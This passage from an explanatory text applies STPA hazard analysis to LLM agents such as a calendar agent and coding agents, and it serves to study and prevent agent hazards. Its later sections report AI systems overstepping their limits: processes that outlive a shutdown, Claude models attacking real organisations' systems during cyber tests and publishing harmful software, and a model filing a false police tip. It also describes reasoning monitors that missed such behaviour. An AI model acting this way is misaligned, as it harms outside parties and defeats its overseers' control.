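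An agent may also start other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and assigns the parts to specialised agents as it goes along. These agents generally cannot see the whole task. An agent told only to "move this event to four" has an even poorer process model than the original calendar agent, and it may not know enough to ask about an interpreter.

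New boxes in the diagram can also lack the control arrows that the old ones had. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios, a program starts further processes, which keep running after someone shuts down the original. The shutdown command works on the original program, but the diagram has no arrow from the engineer to the new processes. Barrett and colleagues list multi-agent and self-modifying systems among the cases their framework does not yet fully address.

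Self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure in response to conditions, pose a related problem. Diemert and Weber (2023) adapt STPA to them in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. They divide such a system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system, analyses its condition, plans changes and carries them out. A shared store of knowledge serves as the managing system's process model. Each change is then a control action, which analysts can examine like any other.

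Diemert and Weber then classify each change by how much the designers can establish about its safety beforehand. Their four types can be applied to the calendar agent as follows:

| Type | What the designers know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety | The agent gives events it has moved a different colour |
| I | Every option is safe in all conditions | It switches between two approved emails that contain only the new time and place |
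| II | Every option is known, but its safety depends on conditions | It moves meetings without the user's approval, but only after all attendees confirm that nothing depends on the old time |
| III | The options are unknown, or nobody can show beforehand that they are safe | It finds and connects a room-booking tool that nobody has reviewed |

The type determines what the analysts check. For Type I, they ask how the system could choose something outside the approved set. For Type II, they also ask how it could be wrong about the conditions. One of Diemert and Weber's examples is a water heater that adjusts its control settings to the flow of water. If it is slow to register a change in the flow, it may choose the wrong settings and overheat the water. A Type III system has to assess each option while running, and the analysts also ask whether it could fail to switch to a safe fallback in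 time.

This assessment can have the same blind spot as the original decision. Diemert and Weber also analysed an underwater vehicle that generates and checks new configurations as it travels. In one scenario, a sensor deteriorates and the vehicle's stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong. The vehicle checks a faster speed against that model, accepts it and records bad data. Similarly, a calendar agent that vets its own new tools might confirm that the room-booking tool leaks no private information but never consider the caterers.

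The division into two systems suggests a partial remedy. In many agents, the same language model chooses the tools and uses them, so one faulty process model affects both decisions. The designers could instead give the IT team, or a separate program, sole authority to add tools. Each addition would be a control action from outside the agent and a reason to revisit the list of stakeholders. The agent would be less flexible because it could no longer add a tool in the middle of a task.

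Diemert and Weber's evidence for their method is limited. They applied it themselves to two published systems and a simple water heater example of their own, none of which contained a language model. They showed that the method can be used on such systems but left open whether it finds more than ordinary STPA would.

Their demand for a fallback still gives designers something concrete to work on. The calendar agent could return to its three original tools and leave any unresolved conflict to the user. A coding agent that has started other agents needs a more elaborate fallback, because the oversight team must be able to stop all of them. The team therefore needs an up-to-date list of running agents. This list has to come from the infrastructure that starts the agents, since an agent's own list might omit some.

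## Finding the actions that are unsafe in some context

The control structure shows which actions each controller can take. In the third step of STPA, the analysts ask when each of these actions could do harm. Leveson and Thomas point out that no action is unsafe in every situation, because engineers would not put such an action in the design. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context, under worst-case conditions in the environment.

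### Four types and five parts

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not give it.
2. The controller gives it.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate four types of unsafe action with a computer that brakes an aircraft automatically after landing. It could fail to brake after touchdown, brake during takeoff, start braking too late, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The second type also includes acting by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction, such as braking too weakly or on one side only. The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time. If the designers replace continuous braking with separate "start" and "stop" commands, releasing the brakes too soon becomes a "stop" command given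 too early.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but their claim covers only the ways an action can go wrong. Analysts still have to think of the contexts, and it takes experiments to learn how many they find.

Each unsafe control action should be written as a statement with five parts. For the deaf attendee's interpreter, the statement would be:

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
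|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | gives | a new time for the meeting | when an attendee has arranged support for the old time | H-3 |

The context must describe the true state of the world. "The agent moves the meeting when it wrongly believes nobody has arranged anything" would be incorrect, because the wrong belief is a possible cause, and analysts look for causes in the fourth step. This rule is useful for effects outside the agent's model because analysts can write down the interpreter's booking as a context even though the agent cannot learn of it.

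The analyst also shouldn't replace the context with the outcome. If the analyst writes "The agent moves the meeting and the interpreter makes a wasted journey", the designers can't tell which moves to prevent.

The analysts also cannot leave out a statement because a safeguard might catch the mistake. For example, they have to keep the statement about the interpreter even though the user approves each move. Leveson and Thomas have analysts assume that safeguards may not work, and they prefer to prevent the unsafe action in any case.

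Linking each unsafe action to a hazard can reveal hazards missed in the first step. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop by MIT and Google, analyse engineers who respond to software failures by rolling back to the previous version. One unsafe control action is rolling back when the current version isn't causing customers any trouble. None of the four hazards they had listed fits this action, so they suggest a fifth, that the company can't keep to its release schedule.

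### The calendar agent's table

The same procedure gives the following table for the two tools with which the calendar agent changes things:

| Type | `update_event` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not move the meeting when the interpreter has already switched to a new time [H-3] | The agent does not email an attendee when the meeting has moved [H-2] |
| Given | The agent moves the meeting when an attendee has arranged support for the old time [H-3] | The agent emails the reason for a move when that reason is private [H-1] |
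| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent moves the meeting before attendees have said whether anything depends on the old time [H-3] | The agent emails the new time after an attendee has set out for the old one [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last row is empty because each call happens all at once, but that depends on how the analysts define the action. If they treated "notify all attendees" as a single action, the last row would include the agent stopping after emailing three of eight people. With one call per person, the same problem appears in the first row as five emails the agent did not send.

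Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements for this agent without using such a table. The agent must not include private information in its notification emails unless the user authorises it, and it must promptly notify the other attendees of every change. These requirements correspond to entries in the `send_email` column, but they don't limit when the agent may move a meeting, which analysts have to consider when they fill in the `update_event` column.

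Once the table is complete, the analysts invert each entry, as they did with the hazards, to get a constraint on the controller. For example, the agent must not move a meeting when an attendee has arranged support for the old time.

### Counting the cases

The table above has one example per cell, but a cell can hold any number of contexts. Analysts can search for them more systematically with a context table, a format that Thomas proposed. As *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains, each column is a variable in the controller's process model, and each row is one combination of values. For every row, the analysts decide whether the action would be hazardous under each of the types.

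Suppose they choose three yes-or-no variables for the calendar agent:

- whether anyone has made arrangements that depend on the old time
- whether the meeting starts within the hour
- whether the reason for the move is private

These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The agent has three tools, including `list_events`, which is included because the agent could read the calendar too late or not at all. Three tools and four types make 12 cells, and checking each cell in eight contexts makes 96 cases. In general, *m* tools and *n* yes-or-no variables give 4*m* × 2ⁿ cases. Each new variable doubles the number of cases, so this agent would have 12,288 cases with ten variables.

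Many cases need little thought. None of the three tools has a duration, which removes a quarter of them. Some variables are also irrelevant to some actions. If the agent changes only the time of a meeting, it doesn't matter whether the reason is private, so four rows are enough:

| Arrangements depend on the old time | Meeting starts within the hour | Is moving the meeting hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
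| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes [H-2] |
| Yes | No | Yes [H-3] |
| Yes | Yes | Yes [H-2, H-3] |

For larger systems, *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) uses a method from software testing to reduce the number of contexts analysts check. They check a set of contexts that includes every combination of values for any two variables, or any three, and so on. With three yes-or-no variables, four of the eight contexts cover every combination for any two. However, a hazard that requires a specific combination of all three values may be in one of the four unchecked contexts.

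Context tables can also reveal conflicts, in which it is hazardous both to take an action and not to take it. Suppose the agent has told everyone that a two o'clock meeting is now at four, and then someone mentions that an interpreter is booked for two. Moving the meeting leaves it without an interpreter, but keeping it at two means the attendees have the wrong time. The designers can avoid this conflict by having the agent ask about arrangements before it announces a new time.

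The analysts chose the variables that define these cases. If they had not thought of arrangements that depend on the meeting's old time, there would be 48 cases instead of 96, and the table would list moving a meeting with more than an hour's notice as safe. Every cell would still be filled, so a reviewer would see no sign that a variable was missing.

Analysts will therefore miss the interpreter if they take the variables only from what the agent can already observe, such as titles, times and guest lists. The hazards are a better source. H-3 mentions the support arranged for a meeting, so variables based on its wording will include that support, provided that the analysts have listed H-3 as a hazard.

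### Stopping an agent too late

The third type of unsafe control action is easy to overlook because the controller takes the right action. In Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company, for example, the oversight team shuts down the agent only after it has produced dangerous or harmful outputs.

No part has to fail for this to happen. In one of their scenarios, the team correctly sees that it must stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue before it reaches the team. The shutdown command works in both scenarios, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts might never consider what happens if the command succeeds half an hour late.

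Stating the problem this way also shows that the company has to set a time limit, because "the team must stop the agent in time" is not a usable constraint without one. The company can then speed up the team or slow down the agent. Carlucci and colleagues include a constraint of the second kind, which requires the system to slow the agent down or hold back its outputs if it works faster than people can oversee it.

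Their table has gaps. One of their eight hazards is that the agent works faster than the oversight team can detect a problem and intervene, but they don't link the late shutdown to it. An engineer who started from that hazard and looked for the actions behind it would miss the clearest example. The table also has no timing entry for the team's other action, replacing the agent's output, although a replacement could also come too late.

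### One arrow for any command

The calendar agent's tools each have a fairly clear purpose. Coding agents usually also have a shell, a program that runs typed commands. An agent can use it to delete files, install software, send data over the internet or start other programs. In the control structure, all of these actions appear as a single arrow labelled "run a shell command".

Carlucci and colleagues give this arrow one row with two entries. The agent may fail to run commands its task requires, or it may run commands that go beyond the task. The second entry covers deleting a database, sending out passwords and switching off a monitor, but it doesn't help an engineer tell these commands from harmless ones. They left the other two cells empty, although shell commands can run for hours and their order often matters. For example, an agent might delete the old copy of a database before the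 new one is complete. A fuller analysis would have to split this row.

It is hard to know where to divide a shell tool into separate actions. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the description of a shell tool that a model would receive, which lists the tool's side effects as "anything the command does". The software around the model blocks some destructive commands by default and lets some read-only ones run without asking, but countless commands are on neither list.

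A single command can have different effects in different projects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete the files left over from an earlier build of a program and then rebuild it. What it deletes depends on instructions in a separate file, so an analyst could not predict the effect from the command alone. In one project it removes only files that the computer can recreate, while in another it removes the source code and its history.

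Agents often can't tell whether an action is unsafe in its context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports a test of four coding agents on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. None reliably prevented the damage. Copilot avoided it in one task, where it read the scripts first, noticed the problem and asked the user what to do.

### Narrower agents

One response is to withhold such a tool from the agent. Doshi and colleagues do this by limiting themselves to agents with one task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why precise limits are harder to set for general-purpose agents. An ordinary app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can decide in advance which permissions it needs. A general-purpose agent gets its task from the user in everyday language and may pick up further instructions while working, so the right limits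 change from task to task.

Doshi and colleagues accept that their approach may make agents less autonomous and less useful. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) provides some evidence of how useful a shell is. It compares five ways of giving agents access to tools on two sets of simulated office tasks. Agents with only Bash, a common shell, scored higher than agents in either of the two arrangements without a shell, and were among the cheapest to run. Adding specific tools to the shell brought no detectable improvement.

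But specific tools sometimes do better than general ones. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents with task-specific tools did better than agents that had to use a web browser, which is also a very general tool. The main difficulty was finding the right tool in a large collection. Agents that had to search for their tools scored 8.4 points lower on average than agents given exactly the ones they needed.

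Both studies concern agents that do many kinds of work. The calendar agent has one job and would gain little from a shell, so keeping its tools narrow reduces its usefulness much less than it would a coding agent's. Fixed rules may not hinder such agents much either. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) finds that enforcing rules such as "refunds above $50 require approval" does not make agents with a specific purpose less useful.

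Even a narrow tool can be open-ended. `send_email` can send any text to any address, and no table can list every sentence that might reveal a medical appointment. Doshi and colleagues mention approved templates as one solution, but templates narrow the tool further and leave the agent less able to negotiate.

### Grouping commands by effect

If an agent needs a shell, the analysts can divide its commands into groups according to what they do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions of this kind for a coding agent. It can freely take actions that are local and reversible, but it must check with the user before taking actions in three other groups. The analysts could give each of these groups its own row in place of the single row for the shell:

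| Effect | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Destroys something | The agent deletes files when no other copy exists |
| Is hard to reverse | The agent overwrites the shared version of the code when a colleague has added work to it |
| Is visible to others | The agent publishes a change before the tests have finished |

Three groups times four types makes 12 cells, the same number as for the calendar agent. The analysts no longer have to think of every command, but somebody or something has to put each command in the right group while the agent runs.

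In the instructions above, the model itself has to do this. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses separate software to sort commands into classes, from read-only access to destructive operations, based on each command's name, its options and the files it mentions. This works when the danger is visible in the command, but `make clean` looks the same whether it deletes leftover build files or source code.

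Wu and colleagues therefore look at what a command actually does. Their system, Caper, runs the command in a sealed-off environment and records its effects, such as changed files and attempts to connect to the internet. A language model then compares these effects with what the user asked for. If the model approves them, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. The results strongly support judging commands by their effects, at least when the harm is hidden in a tool and shows up in the files.

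A trial run can reveal only effects inside the sealed-off environment. If the calendar agent's moves went through a similar check, the record would include the new time but nothing about an interpreter. The checker could flag the move only if the analysts had already named such arrangements as part of the context and given it a way to find out about them.

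## How the agent's picture of its surroundings goes wrong

In the third step, the analysts conclude that the agent must not move a meeting when an attendee has arranged support, such as an interpreter, for the old time. In the fourth, they write loss scenarios, which explain why it might do so anyway. The fix depends on the reason. Giving the agent more information would help if it had none about the interpreter, but not if it had read about the interpreter and still moved the meeting.

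### Causes around the control loop

Leveson and Thomas start from an unsafe control action and work backwards. They give four general reasons why a controller might take it:

- The controller breaks down, for example because it loses power.
- Its way of choosing actions is flawed, or no longer suits the conditions.
- Another controller gives it an unsafe command.
- Its process model does not match reality.

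A process model can go wrong because feedback is incorrect, arrives late or never arrives, because the designers didn't provide any, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback. The analysts also look for safe commands that aren't carried out or don't have the intended effect. A wiring fault may keep a brake command from reaching the brakes, or the brakes may work while the wheels slide on a wet runway.

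Several of these causes can combine. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, so the control system treated the aircraft as still in the air and would not deploy the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway. The pilots wrongly assumed that the system would deploy the reversers as it always did, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

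A list of single causes, such as "switch does not activate", would not show how the two errors made each other worse. Leveson and Thomas call such lists the most common mistake in this step, because they turn the analysis back into a table of component failures.

A scenario also has to explain why the feedback was inadequate. "The agent moves the meeting because it has no information about the interpreter" is therefore incomplete. A complete scenario might be that the attendee booked the interpreter by telephone, the calendar has no field for such arrangements, no tool returns them, and the agent treats the absence of a note as the absence of a booking. The last part is easy to forget. Leveson and Thomas single out controllers that assume a default value when feedback is missing, and an agent that finds no booking in the calendar will usually proceed as if none exists.

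They also warn about controllers that assume their earlier commands worked. The calendar agent might email Bob at an old address, receive confirmation that the message was sent, and assume he has been informed.

Barrett and colleagues have turned these causes into prompts that analysts can use to look for AI-specific ways of losing control. Their framework deliberately leaves out alignment, or whether an AI system's aims match those of the people it works for. This makes the framework more manageable, but analysts cannot always tell from an agent's behaviour whether it misunderstood its situation or understood it and acted anyway.

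### Deriving scenarios from the unsafe action

Beginners can get stuck in the fourth step, because it gives them less structure than the third. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a stricter procedure that derives scenarios from the wording of the unsafe control action. It has four classes, which can be applied to the interpreter as follows:

| Class | General form | Calendar agent |
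|---|---|---|
| 1: Unsafe controller behaviour | The input shows the dangerous context, but the controller acts anyway | The event's notes mention the interpreter, but the agent moves the meeting |
| 2: Unsafe feedback | The context is real, but the input does not show it | The attendee booked by telephone, and nothing the agent reads mentions it |
| 3: Unsafe execution | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The agent leaves the meeting alone, but the calendar carries out an old request that was stuck in a queue |
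| 4: Unsafe process behaviour | The process does not receive the command, but behaves as if it had | Nobody moves the meeting, but a change of time-zone setting shifts it |

The four classes cover every way a given unsafe action can happen. If the controller gave the command, its input either showed the dangerous context (Class 1) or failed to show it (Class 2). If the controller did not give the command, the process either received it from somewhere else (Class 3) or acted without one (Class 4). Thomas suggests that this structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. As with the four types of unsafe control action, such a proof would cover only the contexts that the analysts had already written down.

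Within each class, the analysts look for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. Thomas demonstrates this on the Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe action is shutting down the engines while the lander is in the air. In Class 1, the software shuts down the engines even though the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air. Someone who reads that description is likely to ask for a rule against shutting down without an active landing signal, and the real software had no such rule.

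In Class 2, the lander is in the air but the touchdown sensors do not show it. If no sensor has failed, one that reports a touchdown must have detected enough vibration to trigger the report. The analysts can therefore ask the project's experts what could shake the legs that hard during the descent. Two possible answers are leg deployment and the jolt of the parachute. Thomas reports that experts on a real project answered questions of this kind in under 15 minutes.

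Thomas knew how the lander was lost before working through the example, so the example can't show that the procedure would have found the flaw. But the question is the right one to ask, because the lander project's own test had already produced the answer. The interpreter case is harder, because experts on calendar software may not know how a meeting could depend on something outside the calendar.

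The procedure also covers how a process model changes over time. A controller may fail to update a belief, update it wrongly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon. The calendar agent could read everybody's calendar, wait an hour for its user to approve a move, and then act without rereading the calendars.

Thomas lists 14 applications in fields such as nuclear power, aviation, cars and software, and reports that each one revealed important scenarios that people had previously overlooked, including flaws in already certified aircraft control systems. The procedure's drawbacks, according to Thomas, are that it has more rules and takes longer to teach. These results are encouraging, but they come from the person who developed the procedure. They also don't show what it missed, and a careful second look by any method might have found some of the same flaws.

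### Three faults in a process model

For an AI agent, it helps to sort the errors in a process model into three faults, because each calls for a different correction:

| Fault | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A variable has the wrong value | The agent read the guest list before Bob added two people, so it emails six attendees out of eight | Reading the list again |
| The agent could consult a variable but does not weigh it | The event's notes mention an interpreter, but the agent chooses a new time without regard to them | Something that makes the note count in the decision |
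| A variable is missing | The attendee booked the interpreter by telephone | A new source of information |

Incorrect or late feedback usually produces a wrong value in the controller's model. If the controller ignores correct feedback, the fact is available but does not affect its decisions. If the designers provided no feedback, the variable is missing from the model.

The rental car's anti-theft device had a fixed list of variables, which did not include being on a ferry. A language model's process model instead consists of whatever is in its input and what it learned in training, so it can bring up interpreters without anyone having programmed them in. For such an agent, a variable is missing in practice when the agent can't determine its value from the input and has no tool for finding it.

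In the example Doshi and colleagues use, an agent leaks a medical appointment without weighing facts it could consult. The calendar entry showed what the appointment was for, and the guest list showed who would receive the email. A current language model would almost certainly answer no if asked whether colleagues should learn of a person's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease. The agent therefore had the facts and probably the relevant norm, but its task was to explain a change of time, and nothing in that task prompted it to consider privacy.

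Small changes to the story would produce different faults. Suppose the calendar entry gave only a doctor's name, and everyone in the office knew that the doctor ran a sexual health clinic. An agent that repeated the name would be missing a variable. If the agent instead sent the details to a department-wide address that it took for the user's own, it would have a wrong value. All three versions violate the same safety constraint, so the analysts need a scenario for each. An instruction to think about privacy might prevent the original leak but would do little about the doctor's name.

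To tell the faults apart, an analyst can give a fresh copy of the model the same information and ask it directly about the neglected fact. If it answers correctly, the information was sufficient and the agent did not use it. If it can't answer, either the information is missing or the model can't interpret it. Because the question itself draws attention to the fact, a correct answer shows only that the model can recognise the problem when somebody else raises it.

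Some agents appear not to register even the results of their own work. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven language models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. One task was to calculate an average profit from a file. In the run they describe, the agent found the correct answer early on, then repeated the calculation until it reached the limit of ten turns. Several models showed similar patterns. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent misperceiving the state of the task. If so, the agent failed to take into account an answer that was already in its input.

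That explanation is plausible but not certain, since a model that knew it had finished but did not know how to end the task could produce the same log. The study also covered only four tasks and used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Another of its tasks shows that an agent can act unsafely even when its picture of the situation is accurate. A user asked for a patient's record to be deleted "just for fun". One agent refused, correctly calling the request unethical and illegal, but then opened the file and tried to run code to delete the record. The error lay in how the agent chose its actions, so better feedback about the patient would not have helped.

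### General knowledge and local facts

As the interpreter's booking shows, a language model can contain a great deal of general knowledge about the world and still lack local facts, such as who reads a particular mailing list or that the company's payroll program reads a particular table on the last Friday of every month.

Many such facts exist only in people's heads, in telephone calls or in systems that the agent cannot open. The agent could find others. For example, it could search the company's code for the name of the table and find the payroll program, though it would not find a spreadsheet on an accountant's laptop that uses the same data. Giving the agent a new tool can therefore turn a missing variable into one it can check, but the agent still has to look and then let what it finds affect its decision.

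The other common gap is feedback about results. When the calendar agent moves a meeting, it receives a confirmation that is true but does not show whether everyone can still attend. Leveson and Thomas list this problem among their causes, under sensors that give correct but misleading information. Their example is a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero because the wheels have locked, while the aircraft is still moving.

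Timing makes the gap worse, because the interpreter arrives at two o'clock the next day, long after the agent has finished. A human assistant would probably hear about the problem from the deaf attendee and ask about interpreters next time. An agent will not learn from the complaint unless somebody records it where the agent will read it, or the developers use it to change the system. The agent could therefore make the same mistake every week while its log shows successful calls.

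### Side effects of incomplete models

Researchers studied this problem before language models could operate tools. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews the early work, which mostly concerned robots, self-driving cars and simulated worlds. It defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the ones an agent intends. These effects arise because the agent's actions affect aspects of the world that its model and objective don't cover.

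An agent's model of its surroundings can lack a variable. For example, a self-driving car might pass every test for obeying traffic rules and yielding to pedestrians, then drive through a puddle and soak somebody on the pavement. If its model includes travel time but not splashing, driving fast through the puddle is the best plan according to that model. A model can also have the wrong value for a variable. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor because it mistook her hair for dust.

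Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know about its side effects in advance:

- They are hard to identify beforehand, so designers often leave them out of the model.
- The place where people use the system may differ from the place where its developers tested it. The problem with the vacuum cleaner came to light only after the product reached Asia.
- People disagree about which effects are undesirable, and their preferences are hard to write down.

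They also distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as harmful. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that its owner minds.

Several methods in their review give the agent a penalty for disturbing its surroundings. The agent compares the state of the world after its action with a baseline, such as the state at the start, and tries to maximise

*R* − λ × *d*(*s*, *b*)

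*R* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state after the action, *b* is the baseline, *d* measures how far *s* is from *b*, and λ sets how much weight that distance gets. The advantage is that nobody has to list every vase the robot might break, because breaking any of them increases *d*.

But the agent can calculate *d* only from the features it represents. Suppose the calendar agent represents each meeting by its time, title and guests. Resolving a conflict is worth 5 points, and moving one meeting counts as a disturbance of 1. With λ = 2, the move scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the agent makes it. The score is also 3 when an interpreter is booked for the meeting, because the booking is not among the features. With λ = 6, the move scores −1 in both cases, so the agent leaves the meeting where it is. No value of λ makes the agent move the meeting when there is no interpreter and leave it when there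 is one, since it represents both cases identically.

A high penalty would protect the interpreter, but only by making the agent reluctant to resolve any conflict. Methods that penalise a loss of the ability to pursue other goals have the same limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that these methods assume the agent's representation is good enough to calculate the deviations, and are not directly suited to cases where the representation does not match the environment.

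They also describe a partial solution from their earlier work. A person who sees the harm penalizes the agent in proportion to how severe the harm is, and the agent learns to avoid the action as much as it can without straying too far from the best plan for its task. The agent does not need to observe the harm itself, so the car only has to detect puddles and receive penalties for driving through them fast. The approach is less promising in the interpreter example, because the agent observes neither the harm nor the booking that leads to it. It might learn from repeated complaints that moving this attendee's meetings is risky, but not which meetings.

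This argument applies only partly to language models, because they can represent the possibility of an interpreter even if no designer has defined a feature for it. But a penalty that such a model calculates by itself still depends on a guess about how common interpreters are, and the model has to ask somebody to improve on that guess.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that some of its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine belonging to a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.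 But a misconfiguration had left it with internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew this.

In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic judged that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had recklessly pursued their task. Its first account had leaned towards treating the incidents as a plain case of a wrong value, which is what they look like, since the designers gave the agent a false statement and the agent acted on it. That account called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, though it noted that one model had continued its attack after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

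The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth involved different models, which responded differently to similar false information:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed | It did not weigh the evidence available to it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Continued its attack in all four runs | It had a wrong value for permission |
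| An internal research model | It was on a replica of the internet, and later that its target was real | Broke into a company's system, then stopped | It had a wrong value, which it later corrected |

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only about 1% of its steps.

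This comparison probably exaggerates the neglect. The fresh copies answered a direct question, whereas the original model was busy with its task. Its designers had also explicitly told it that everything was simulated, which gave it a reason to discount realistic details. A second experiment provides stronger evidence of neglect. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the software, and added signs that the network was real. The model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

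If an agent's stated belief changes but its behaviour does not, correcting the belief will not be enough. In STPA terms, part of the fault is in how the agent chooses its actions, as with the agent that refused to delete the patient's record and then tried to. Only an unambiguous statement that a machine was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by its original route. A reminder to stay within the named systems worked 90% of the time when it came last in the model's input but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, so a fact's influence on behaviour can evidently depend on where it appears.

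Opus 4.7 did not consider whether the owner had agreed to the attack. The real company shared its name with the fictional target, and the instructions did not define which systems the exercise included, so the model fell back on a convenient assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so better information would have helped in this case.

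A false belief that the internet was simulated cannot explain every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access for that test.

The people in charge also lacked the feedback they needed. Anthropic and its partner believed that the test environment had no outside connection and wrote this into the agent's instructions, so the agent's error was a copy of theirs. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem.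 The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions either.

Only some kinds of monitoring would have filled this gap. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Such monitors take their picture of the agent's surroundings from the agent itself. Other monitors, which can block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

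The designers could certainly have listed the hazard, since "the agent attacks a machine when that machine belongs to an outsider" is an obvious unsafe control action for a system built to attack machines. Thomas's second class would then have prompted the analysts to ask how the environment could be connected when everyone's information indicated that it was not. They could have found the answer, since Anthropic identified the first three incidents within a day of starting to look.

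The models' responses were harder to foresee. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Analysts could not have predicted these rates from a control structure, but they did not need them to see that an attacking agent should have no connection to outsiders' machines.

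### A false tip to the police

The second disclosure involved a much more ordinary action, filling in a web form. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed on the site.

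The model most likely failed to weigh facts available to it. The site's address, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicated what the form was for, and language models generally encode the facts that detectives follow up tips and that murder victims have families. The model had been assigned to perform an example task, which gave it a reason to fill in the form but not to consider who would read it. The submission is also consistent with a wrong value in the model's picture of its surroundings. If it mistook the page for a practice copy, it may have weighed the consequences and concluded that there were none. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the kind of replay that Anthropic carried out on the cybersecurity tests.

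In either case, the model could not know who would read the tip, how quickly they would act, or whether it would divert them from other work. A web form typically confirms that a submission has arrived, and in this assignment that confirmation would have looked like success.

The people running the model also lacked timely feedback. CBS News, in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. A rule that alerted someone whenever the model submitted a form to an outside site could have shortened that delay to minutes, regardless of what the model understood about its situation. Such an error is also hard for the recipient to trace, because a false tip from a model can look much like one from a person.

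The unsafe control action is "the agent submits a form when a real recipient may act on it", which covers police tips, job applications, restaurant bookings and complaints to a council. The designers could have identified it without listing this particular website, which they could not reasonably have foreseen because the assignment used pages selected at random. An analyst could have reached it by asking who might be worse off if the agent pressed "submit" on a live page. This hazard was easier to foresee than the rental company's, because the designers only had to remember that people read web forms, while the company's engineers had to think of ferries.

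Even if someone had written the action down, they would still have had to decide who would prevent it. Anderson reports that Anthropic disclosed a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If the model had been told to stop there, someone had already identified the dangerous step but relied on the model to avoid it.

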